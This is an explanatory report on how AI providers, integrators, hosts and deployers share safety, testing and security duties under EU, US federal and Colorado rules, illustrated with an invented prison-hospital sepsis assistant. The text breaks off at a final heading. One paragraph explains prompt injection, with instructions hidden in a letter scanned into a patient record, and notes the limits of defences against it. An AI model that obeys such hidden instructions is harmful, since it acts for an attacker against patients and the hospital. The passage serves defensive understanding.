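# How AI providers and deployers divide responsibility for safety, staging and readiness

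## Who are the provider and the deployer, and what lies between building an AI system and using it?

Several organisations usually share the work of putting an artificial intelligence (AI) system into use. The provider develops the system, or the model at its core, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. For example, a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and so is a bank that scores loan applicants with software it has bought. A system can fail because the provider missed a flaw in the model, or because the deployer used a sound model for a task nobody had tested it on.

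There are often two other companies between the provider and the deployer. An integrator builds a product on another company's model and supplies it to the deployer. A host, usually a cloud company, runs the computers the model operates on. Any of the four may also bring in an outside evaluator, who neither built the system nor will use it, to test it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Their coverage is densest around the large providers and leaves out private deals, so it probably undercounts deployers such as hospitals and prisons. Many organisations also hold more than one role. OpenAI does research, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot, so whether it counts as provider or deployer depends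 on the case.

The terms vary between documents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, and "user" for the organisation at the end, which is the deployer under EU law. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European security standard, uses "developers" and "system operators". A system operator may be either the organisation that uses the system or a contractor that installs it on that organisation's behalf.

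Roles can also shift after the sale, because a deployer that retrains a model on its own data does some of a provider's work. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that the deployer should take on a provider's duties only if the retraining significantly changes the risks, for example by removing safety layers. Writing better instructions for the model, or giving it documents to consult, does not change the model itself.

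### An invented case: the prison hospital

Suppose a prison hospital buys an assistant that reads patient records and flags likely sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. An AI laboratory trained the general-purpose model inside it. An integrator wrote the software that pulls temperatures, blood results and nurses' notes from the record, sends them to the model and turns its output into an alert. A host operates the closed government cloud where the assistant runs, and the laboratory's staff cannot access that cloud. The laboratory is the model's provider and the prison hospital is the deployer. The integrator supplies the finished assistant under its own name, so to staff on the ward it looks like the provider too.

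Each party sees a different part of this. The laboratory knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, and only the laboratory can retrain it from scratch, but it may never have heard of the prison. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) attributes this gap in knowledge to the technology. The builder of a system for one task, such as screening tenants, starts from data about that task and so has to know what the system is for. The builder of a general-purpose model does not need to know, because others can adapt the finished model later without consulting anyone.

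The integrator can change which data reach the model and how strong a suspicion triggers an alert, but it cannot fix the model. Reed and colleagues point out that firms in this position are often smaller and less technically capable than the laboratories. The host controls the machines and the connections to them. The hospital knows its patients, its staff and its night rota, and it can ignore an alert or switch the assistant off, but it may know nothing of failures that the laboratory has already recorded. An outside evaluator sees only what the others choose to show and does not change the system. The patient is what Reed and colleagues call the recipient, someone affected by the system who had no part in producing it, and a patient who is a prisoner cannot go to another hospital.

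### From development to withdrawal

ETSI divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It puts testing under development and mentions it again in a note under deployment, but it has no separate phase for trying a system where it will be used or for deciding to start using it. Both steps deserve their own names, because this is when the provider's evidence is first checked against the deployer's circumstances.

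During development, the laboratory tests the model and the integrator tests the assistant. ETSI requires developers to test whatever they release and recommends that they document its intended scope, its limitations and how it may fail. At delivery, the host or the deployer receives the files or access to them. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches, so the recipient can use it to check that the right model arrived, but not whether the model is good at detecting sepsis.

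The next step is staging, in which people try out a system in a copy of its working environment, called a staging environment, before real use. For the prison hospital, the copy would have the same record software and network rules, but with old or made-up records in place of those of live patients. The value of the trial depends on how closely the copy resembles the ward. ETSI requires system operators to test before deployment with support from developers, and recommends that developers share their own findings to inform those tests.

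A readiness review is a formal check of whether a system, its users and its support are ready for real use, and it ends in a decision on whether to proceed. The assistant might perform well in staging and still be unready because the night nurses do not know what to do with an alert, or nobody answers the integrator's phone after six.

In operation, the deployer uses the system and keeps logs. Eventually a new version of the model arrives, the hospital reorganises its records, or a doctor starts using the sepsis flag to decide who gets a bed. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, which in practice sends the assistant back to staging. The last stage is withdrawal, when the parties have to delete data and settings securely. By then, the ward needs another way of catching sepsis.

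The table gives the usual division of work in the example. A contract or a statute may move any of these tasks.

| Stage | Party | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Laboratory, integrator | Train and test the model; build and test the assistant |
| Delivery | Integrator, host | Transfer the files and documents; check the hashes |
| Staging | Prison hospital, with the integrator | Try the assistant on a copy of the hospital's systems |
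| Readiness review | Prison hospital, with evidence from an outside evaluator | Decide whether to proceed |
| Operation | Prison hospital, host | Act on alerts and keep logs; run the machines |
| Change | Laboratory, integrator, prison hospital | Announce changes; test again before use |
| Withdrawal | Prison hospital, host | Stop use; delete data and settings |

### A service or a delivered copy

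How much a provider can do after delivery depends mostly on where the model runs. When a deployer uses a model as a service, the model stays on computers that the provider controls, and the deployer sends prompts and receives answers over a network. So the provider can watch for misuse, quickly add a filter, replace the model or close the deployer's account.

A delivered copy is different because the model's files sit in someone else's environment. One example is Claude Gov, a version of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, which is run by the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the department, describes the arrangement. Anthropic supplies the model and has no further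 role in its deployment. It cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. The model does not change by itself, so improving it means training a new one to replace it. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what its model may be used for, binds the department only by contract. Much of this account rests on evidence from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it held no hidden controls, but the government did not rebut that evidence.

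Many arrangements fall between the two. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large host, rents out several companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the provider delivers a model and AWS copies it into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and outputs. The customer uses the model like any other service, but for the provider the arrangement is much closer to delivering a copy.

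Monitoring can continue even when the provider cannot see how its model is used, if the host takes over the job and the customer accepts this. AWS's *Data retention* describes such an arrangement for three recent Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, and AWS carries it out. AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, may read them, and does not pass them to Anthropic. A customer whose settings forbid all retention cannot use these models unless it qualifies for an exemption. Most models on the service have no such condition.

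At the far end, anyone can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* says that after such a release OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access, even if an attacker retrains the model to do harm. It also warns that firms may have to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products. A deployer that assumes a downloaded model includes the same filters as the hosted product may therefore be running it without them.

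### Restricted environments

A restricted environment is a setting where law, secrecy or security limits who may enter, connect or see data. Secrecy rules close a classified network to anyone without a clearance. Hospitals and banks must keep their patients' and customers' information confidential. Prisons put security first and may turn away an engineer carrying a laptop. A prison hospital has both the prison's limits and the hospital's.

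A restricted deployment can still be connected to the internet. A hospital, for example, may use a model over the internet but have no right to show the provider the record on which the model went wrong. The strictest case is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet. Google sells an air-gapped cloud that includes AI models and is designed to stay permanently disconnected from the internet and from Google's public cloud. It also offers a connected version, in which Google manages the hardware inside the customer's building.

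When a system runs behind an air gap, people on the inside have to do the host's work, often in more than one team. In Google's documentation for the air-gapped product, infrastructure operators install the hardware, apply patches and watch for security alerts; platform administrators decide who can access what; and application operators develop, test and monitor the software that people use. Google adds that every organisation divides these roles differently. The prison hospital would have to find out which team in the government cloud would notice if the sepsis assistant stopped running overnight.

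Restriction also cuts off the usual ways a provider learns about its product. Usage figures, error reports and logs stay inside the deployer's environment, so the provider knows only what the deployer sends out.

### Why split the work, and on what principle?

The most obvious reason for dividing the work is that specialists do their own part better and more cheaply, which Cen and colleagues regard as the origin of the chain. Hacker and colleagues conservatively estimate that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, costs around one hundred million dollars, which no prison hospital can afford. The laboratory cannot validate its model on the patients of every hospital that might buy it.

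Separation also allows one party to check another's work. ETSI recommends but does not require independent testers with relevant skills for security testing. For Claude Gov, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that cloud companies and the Department of War evaluate each new model before the department approves it, and that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the evaluation. But people who did not help build a model know less about where to look for its faults.

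Deployers can also have legal authority that the provider lacks, however well the provider understands the model. For example, a doctor may order treatment and a prison governor may move a prisoner, but the firm that sold them the software may do neither.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A duty should fall on whoever can change the system, knows or could know of the danger, and gains from the use. The rule works well when the same party meets all these criteria. If a model repeats personal details from its training data, the laboratory can find and reduce the fault, but a hospital could not. If doctors start to trust a diagnostic tool too much, the hospital is the one that can foresee this and train them. Teichmann concludes that this division gives no party a task it cannot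 carry out and lets none escape responsibility by blaming the others.

Reed and colleagues stress that a party can be responsible only if it has both knowledge and control at the same time, and they find that no single party in an AI supply chain has the complete picture. A supplier may keep a known risk to itself for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created one. Some risks come from the way the parts interact and appear only once the system is in use. They propose leaving the main responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, while giving its suppliers a share based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented.

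In the prison hospital, control, knowledge and benefit can easily fall to different parties. Suppose the assistant misses sepsis when nurses write their notes in a shorthand peculiar to the prison. The laboratory could train a model to read the shorthand but has never seen any of it. The integrator could rewrite the software that prepares the notes, but it tested on notes from ordinary hospitals, where everything worked. The nurses see the patients whom the assistant missed but may put each case down to bad luck. The integrator and the laboratory therefore have control, the nurses have limited knowledge of the problem, and everyone who earned a fee or saved an hour of nursing time has benefited. Somebody has to take examples of the notes from the ward to a person who can change the software, and in a closed cloud somebody else has to approve their release.

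## What does the law require of each side before a system goes into use?

The European Union (EU) has the most detailed law on this question, the Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (AI Act). It assigns most of the work before use to the provider and mainly requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. US federal policy gives deployers more of this work by requiring the agency that deploys a system to test it.

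Most of the AI Act's duties before use concern high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law already requires an independent body to assess, as with many medical devices. It also counts if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, emergency patient triage or assessing whether an offender will reoffend. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, so none of those described below applies yet.

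### The provider's duties

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process from development until the system leaves service. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and predictable misuse. It must design out these risks where it can, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and warn or train deployers about any risk that is left. It must also test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds it chose in advance. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or the information it supplies, so it doesn't cover, for example, a shortage of nurses on the ward.

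How far these duties reach depends on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A sales brochure can therefore add to a provider's duties. If the integrator advertises its sepsis assistant to prisons, prison wards are part of the intended purpose, and under Article 10 the training and testing data must suit that setting. An integrator that advertises only to general hospitals can argue that it didn't have to examine prison nurses' notes. It would still have to consider predictable misuse, such as a doctor using the sepsis flag to decide who gets a bed.

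The provider also writes technical documentation for regulators (Article 11), builds in automatic logging (Article 12) and makes the system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose (Article 15). Article 17 requires a quality management system, which means written procedures for design, testing, data handling and dealing with regulators. The deployer receives instructions for use, which under Article 13 must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous, the input data it needs and the oversight it requires. Where appropriate, they also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people.

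Before the sale, a conformity assessment must show that the system meets these requirements. For most Annex III purposes, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess some biometric systems and many medical devices. For those medical devices, the existing assessment also covers the new requirements. The CE mark therefore does not always mean that an outsider has checked the system. If a notified body took part, its number appears beside the mark.

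### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires much less of the deployer. It must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do the job. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. Once the system is running, the deployer must also monitor it and keep logs.

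Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must also notify the national regulator. The duty covers only Annex III systems, and not all of those, so it doesn't apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

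Neither article expressly requires the deployer to test the system before using it. If the provider's instructions require local testing, the deployer must do it. Otherwise the Act relies on the provider's tests, and a hospital could comply without first running the system on a copy of its own records.

### Human oversight

Article 14(3) divides human oversight measures into those the provider builds into the system, where technically feasible, and those it identifies for the deployer to carry out. The provider may use either kind or both, in proportion to the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The integrator of the sepsis assistant might build in a display of the readings behind each alert and a button that switches the assistant off. It might leave the hospital to have a nurse retake the patient's temperature before calling a doctor. Both kinds of measure are meant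 to ensure that the person in charge understands the system's limits, does not trust it too readily, and can overrule or stop it.

The provider therefore sets the deployer's share of oversight as well as its own, often without having seen the ward. Suppose the instructions require a doctor to review each alert within half an hour, and the prison hospital has no doctor at night. Under Article 26, the hospital may organise its own staff but may not drop the measure, so it would have to find a doctor on call or leave the assistant off overnight. Article 9 is meant to prevent such a mismatch by requiring the provider to consider what training and experience it can expect of deployers and where they will probably use the system. But the Act does not require the hospital to send the integrator its night rota before it buys the system.

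### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the provider's duties by rebranding, modifying or repurposing a system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, from its online edition of the Act, gives the current rules. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may leave the duties with the original provider. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk, or if it gives a new, high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot. If the prison hospital set up an ordinary office chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency, it would probably become a provider even without altering the model.

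A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Because planned changes do not count, a deployer has good reason to raise likely adaptations with the provider before that assessment.

After any of these changes, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing and validation. It may still protect its trade secrets.

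The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable for a firm that sells a chatbot for office work and does not want to support a hospital's experiment. But one sentence in a usage policy could then leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to carry them out. The exception probably matters only for systems that were not high-risk at first, because a system that is already high-risk cannot be turned into one.

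### What the model's provider owes

The laboratory in the prison hospital example supplies a model rather than a finished system, so its duties come mainly from Article 53. The provider of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. This information must at least cover the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits, its usage policy, the technical means of integrating it and the origin of its training data. The laboratory must also keep fuller documentation for regulators, including its test results, but it does not have to test the model on sepsis.

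Article 53 requires the laboratory to give information about the model to the integrator, but not to the hospital. The hospital therefore relies on the integrator's instructions for that information.

For high-risk systems, Article 25(4) goes further than Article 53 by requiring the integrator and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies this covers, so the laboratory clearly has to make such an agreement.

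Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the duty to inform downstream firms, unless they pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The duty to make a written agreement also has an exemption for open-source tools, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models. An integrator that downloads an open-source general-purpose model therefore appears to need a written agreement with a company that may not know the integrator exists.

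### What changed in 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act just before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its preamble that delays to technical standards and to national arrangements for assessing systems had made compliance harder than expected. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out the new dates, which appear below with the unchanged date for model providers.

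| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III purposes | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
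| Final date for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to an Annex III system that is on the market before December 2027 unless it is later substantially modified. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without those duties ever applying. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

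The rules for medical devices may change again before they apply. The Act now lets the Commission limit many of the high-risk duties where existing product law protects people equally well, and the Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. This general duty is weaker than the earlier one, which required them to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI.

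The new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, divide responsibility according to control. A provider may not supply a system that is intended to produce the banned material, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing such material. The European Parliament and Council add that a provider that keeps effective control of a system, for example through a web interface, may also need to follow up cases of misuse. A provider that has only delivered a copy usually cannot do that.

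### Military, defence and national security

The Act does not apply to AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers any organisation, including private contractors working for a defence ministry. For these systems, the Act requires no conformity assessment, instructions for use, trained overseer or impact assessment. Any duties have to come from national law, the contract or the ministry's own policy.

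The word "exclusively" keeps the exclusion fairly narrow. If an army lends an image recognition system to the police for ordinary police work, the Act covers that use. The Act also covers prisons, because it has no general exclusion for law enforcement, and the definitions in Osborne Clarke's copy count carrying out criminal penalties as law enforcement. Running a system in a closed government cloud does not by itself exclude it from the Act.

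The Act is harder to apply to a military hospital. If the integrator also sells its sepsis assistant to civilian hospitals, it still has a provider's obligations for those sales, and the army would probably receive the same instructions for use. But the army could argue that its use is exclusively military. If that were accepted, the Act would not require it to follow those instructions.

The Act's defence exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models, whereas its exclusion for scientific research mentions both. A laboratory that sells one general-purpose model to civilian and military customers therefore probably keeps its duties under Article 53. Its duties for a model made only for defence are less clear.

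### The prison hospital under the EU rules

Suppose the prison hospital is in the EU and buys the sepsis assistant after August 2028, with the current rules still in place. The assistant informs diagnosis, so EU medical device law would require a notified body to assess it, and that requirement makes it high-risk. The integrator is the provider because it sells the assistant under its own name. It has to manage the risks, test the assistant, write the instructions and complete the conformity assessment. The laboratory documents the model and agrees with the integrator on access and help. The host supplies a service the assistant depends on, so it probably needs a written agreement with the integrator too.

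The hospital must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the alerts and check that its notes are suitable input. It does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment, even though its patients are prisoners, because the assistant is high-risk as a medical device and not under Annex III. Data protection law would probably require a separate assessment of how the hospital handles patients' records.

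The hospital could become a provider through a single change in how it handles the nurses' shorthand. If it tells nurses to write in full, or expands the abbreviations before the notes reach the assistant, it is managing its input data as a deployer should. But retraining the model on the hospital's own notes would change the system. Unless the integrator planned for such retraining in the conformity assessment, the integrator's evidence of accuracy would no longer apply to the assistant on the ward, and the hospital would become the provider because it had made a substantial modification.

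The hospital would then need its own risk management, technical documentation, quality management system and conformity assessment. The integrator would have to help, but few prison hospitals could do the rest, so letting the integrator make the change would be more realistic. Unlike the rule Hacker and colleagues propose, the Act's test depends more on what the original provider planned than on how much the risks change. Even retraining that made the assistant safer could therefore turn the hospital into a provider.

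If a doctor uses the sepsis flag to allocate beds without changing the system, the hospital has more likely broken its duty to follow the instructions than become a provider.

### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda to US federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they buy it. Both are instructions to agencies, so they apply to a company only through its contract. Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2026) traces the required practices to a decade of advocacy and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and explains that the Trump administration kept a version of them.

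The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that medical diagnosis and patient risk assessment are high-impact uses, so a sepsis assistant in a federal prison hospital would probably qualify.

Before deployment, the agency must test such a system in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world, even if it cannot see the code, model or data. In that case, it may query the service and study the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and obtain the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment and have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. Finally, an official must sign to accept the risk.

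M-25-22 is meant to secure the access that this testing requires. When comparing bids, agencies must test the products as far as practicable, and should consider building a test environment on their own networks. Contracts must give the agency the access and time to evaluate the system independently. The agency must use data that it has defined itself. This data should resemble the data in real use and be kept from the vendor, so that the vendor cannot tune its product to the test. Keeping it from the vendor is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, under which an agency may give the vendor evaluation data. An agency that lets the vendor run the tests must watch closely and require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

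These duties have several exceptions. A small, short pilot can go ahead without the full set of practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency must still apply them where practicable. The officer may also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence and for commanding military forces. M-25-21 leaves those to other policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

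M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt the practices or stop using the AI. At the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Some had met the requirements and a few had apparently missed the deadline. Others, including the Department of Energy, had reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removed the duty to test them.

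The memorandum was still guiding agencies in the autumn of 2026, but other parts of the government had begun to narrow it. Alder reports in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies in August that most AI for evaluating job applicants is not high-impact. The office reasoned that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can still strongly influence who gets the job. This is a good objection because an official has little way of knowing when to distrust a summary if the tool hasn't been tested. A hospital could use the office's reasoning to exempt a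 sepsis alert that a nurse always checks.

The Department of Homeland Security went further with a directive that took effect in September. It lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement, even a ban on a particular use, Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the limits in M-25-21 should still apply to the practices it covers. Critics told Wilkinson that an official could easily argue around that condition, and that the directive requires no independent review and sets no expiry date. Like M-25-21, the directive also tells the department to share its AI models with other parts of government. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that one office could use a model that another had tested and reviewed for a different mission.

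The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, finds that leaving so much to each agency makes consistent implementation harder. Procurement may become more uniform because the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued standard AI contract language that took effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The agency issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

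### Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024 but repealed it about six weeks before it was due to take effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to an article published in May (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

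The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. The developer, Colorado's term for the provider, must tell deployers about the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and types of training data. It must also explain how to use and monitor the system and how people should review its output, and give notice of important updates. The deployer must tell people that it uses such technology. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law does not require either side to test the system or assess its impact before use.

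Colorado has its own version of the rule that a deployer can become a provider. Anyone who deliberately changes a technology's use so that the law covers it becomes a developer, and the earlier developer loses that status for the changed system. A general chatbot stays outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for the decisions the law covers and its usage policy forbids them. As in the EU, a provider can therefore limit its duties through its usage policy.

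Hospitals covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of these duties, except in employment decisions. They must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and fuller disclosures if they use AI to decide who gets financial assistance. Medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees are also exempt, so a sepsis assistant could be exempt from Colorado's documentation duties on both grounds.

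## Who answers for security when the model runs on someone else's cloud?

Before a US federal agency can use an AI system it has tested under M-25-21, an official must sign an authorisation to operate, accepting the security risk of running the system. If the system runs in a commercial cloud, that risk depends largely on the work of other organisations.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. According to AWS's *Shared responsibility*, AWS secures the buildings, the machines and the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer secures whatever it runs on top, so it patches its own operating systems and applications and sets its own firewall rules. The split depends on the service. A hospital that uses a model through Bedrock, for example, has no server to patch. Some duties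 fall on both sides. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS and the customer are each responsible for training their own employees.

On Bedrock, the model's provider can't enter the accounts where its model runs, so it has to do nearly all of its security work before delivery. Its contract terms for the model still matter, and AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* advises customers to check them along with the host's terms for the service.

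A model also has no access control of its own, so any record in a prompt may come out in the answer. If the sepsis assistant sent the model the whole ward's notes, a nurse asking about one patient could read about another. The integrator therefore has to check what each nurse is allowed to see before it sends anything to the model. AWS advises customers to consider a retrained model as sensitive as the most sensitive data used to train it, so a model retrained on the prison's medical notes would need the same protection as the notes.

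Responsibility for preventing prompt injection is harder to assign to one party. In this attack, someone hides instructions to the model in ordinary text, such as a letter that a hospital scans into a patient's record. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes prevention the customer's job and compares the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. With SQL injection, the database company supplies a secure database and the application's builder checks what people type. But a programmer can stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, whereas a language model processes both as one stream of text. Its resistance depends partly on training that only its provider can change. The customer can filter inputs, limit what the assistant can do and test it with hostile text, as AWS recommends, but can't remove the weakness alone.

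### How a US government authorisation works

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services for the whole US government, so that each agency does not have to repeat the full assessment. In May 2026, FedRAMP began calling its approvals "certifications" and replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with classes A to D. Class D corresponds to High, and many companies still use the old name.

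The host first decides what to submit for assessment. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the submission must include everything likely to handle federal data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If it includes another company's product, the host must document how and why it uses the product and what limits the risk to the data. An independent assessor usually examines the service, and FedRAMP makes the final assessment.

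For military work, the host also needs approval at one of the Department of War's impact levels, which still carry the old "DoD" label. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and Level 6 covers information classified as Secret.

FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* tells agencies to describe the planned use, the data and any prohibited uses before they review a host's paperwork. The agency categorises its system and selects security measures, called controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) SP 800-53 catalogue.

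Next, the agency reads the host's certification package to see which controls it can inherit. An inherited control is a security measure that one party relies on another to carry out, such as guarding a data centre. The agency records that it relies on the guards but does not inspect them itself. Many controls are only partly inherited. For example, the host may log every sign-in, but the agency has to collect and read the log.

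Hosts list the controls left to the customer in a customer responsibility matrix. Since March 2026 they have also had to supply a secure configuration guide, which Coalfire's *Navigating FedRAMP Rev 5 BIRs in 2026* describes as a supplement to the matrix. Agencies must read the guide, but it may contain little about AI, because the only content that FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires is about top-level administrator accounts and the security settings that only those accounts can change.

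The agency configures the service and tests its own part of the security. It checks that staff can sign in through its identity system, that logs reach the people who watch for attacks, and that staff can carry out the recovery procedures. It describes these arrangements in a system security plan. The authorising official then signs the authorisation to operate, which should state the approved use and data, the required settings, any restrictions and the conditions for continued use.

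FedRAMP stresses that the authorisation covers the agency's system, not the cloud service by itself. The certification is evidence about the host's work, but the authorising official accepts the risk of how the agency uses the service. If the hospital left a former employee's account open and someone used it to steal records, the hospital could not defend itself by pointing to the host's certification.

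The official has limited power to demand more evidence from the host. Since July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has barred agencies from requiring extra material from a certified service unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This saves hosts from answering the same questions for dozens of agencies. The rule's title refers to security requirements, so it probably doesn't prevent an agency from seeking the access for testing that M-25-22 requires. The rules recommend, but don't require, that agencies review the host's regular security reports after the authorisation.

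### Which Claude products have approval

Anthropic's *Claude for government* lists the approvals for each way of obtaining Claude.

| Product | Where it runs | FedRAMP High | Impact Level 5 | Classified use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Palantir's platform | Yes | No | In pilot |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS GovCloud | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Gov models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS classified regions | No | No | Yes |
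| Claude on Vertex AI | Google Cloud | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Enterprise | Anthropic's commercial service | No | No | No |

Anthropic explains that FedRAMP and the impact levels apply to cloud services, and that a model is only a software component, so an agency may be able to use a model through one supplier but not another. Anthropic's own API, which lets customers' software connect directly to Claude, has no FedRAMP certification. Claude Enterprise isn't certified either, even when bought through AWS's online marketplace, but Anthropic is seeking certification for it at the Moderate level.

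Anthropic sells Claude for Government but runs it inside a security boundary that belongs to Palantir, a data analysis company. Anthropic inherits Palantir's controls, and the agency relies on both companies. Agencies have to search for the product under Palantir's name on FedRAMP's marketplace.

Security approval also doesn't guarantee that an agency may buy the product. In March 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts Claude's use in the department's contracts regardless of the host's impact level.

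### Why AWS approves each model separately

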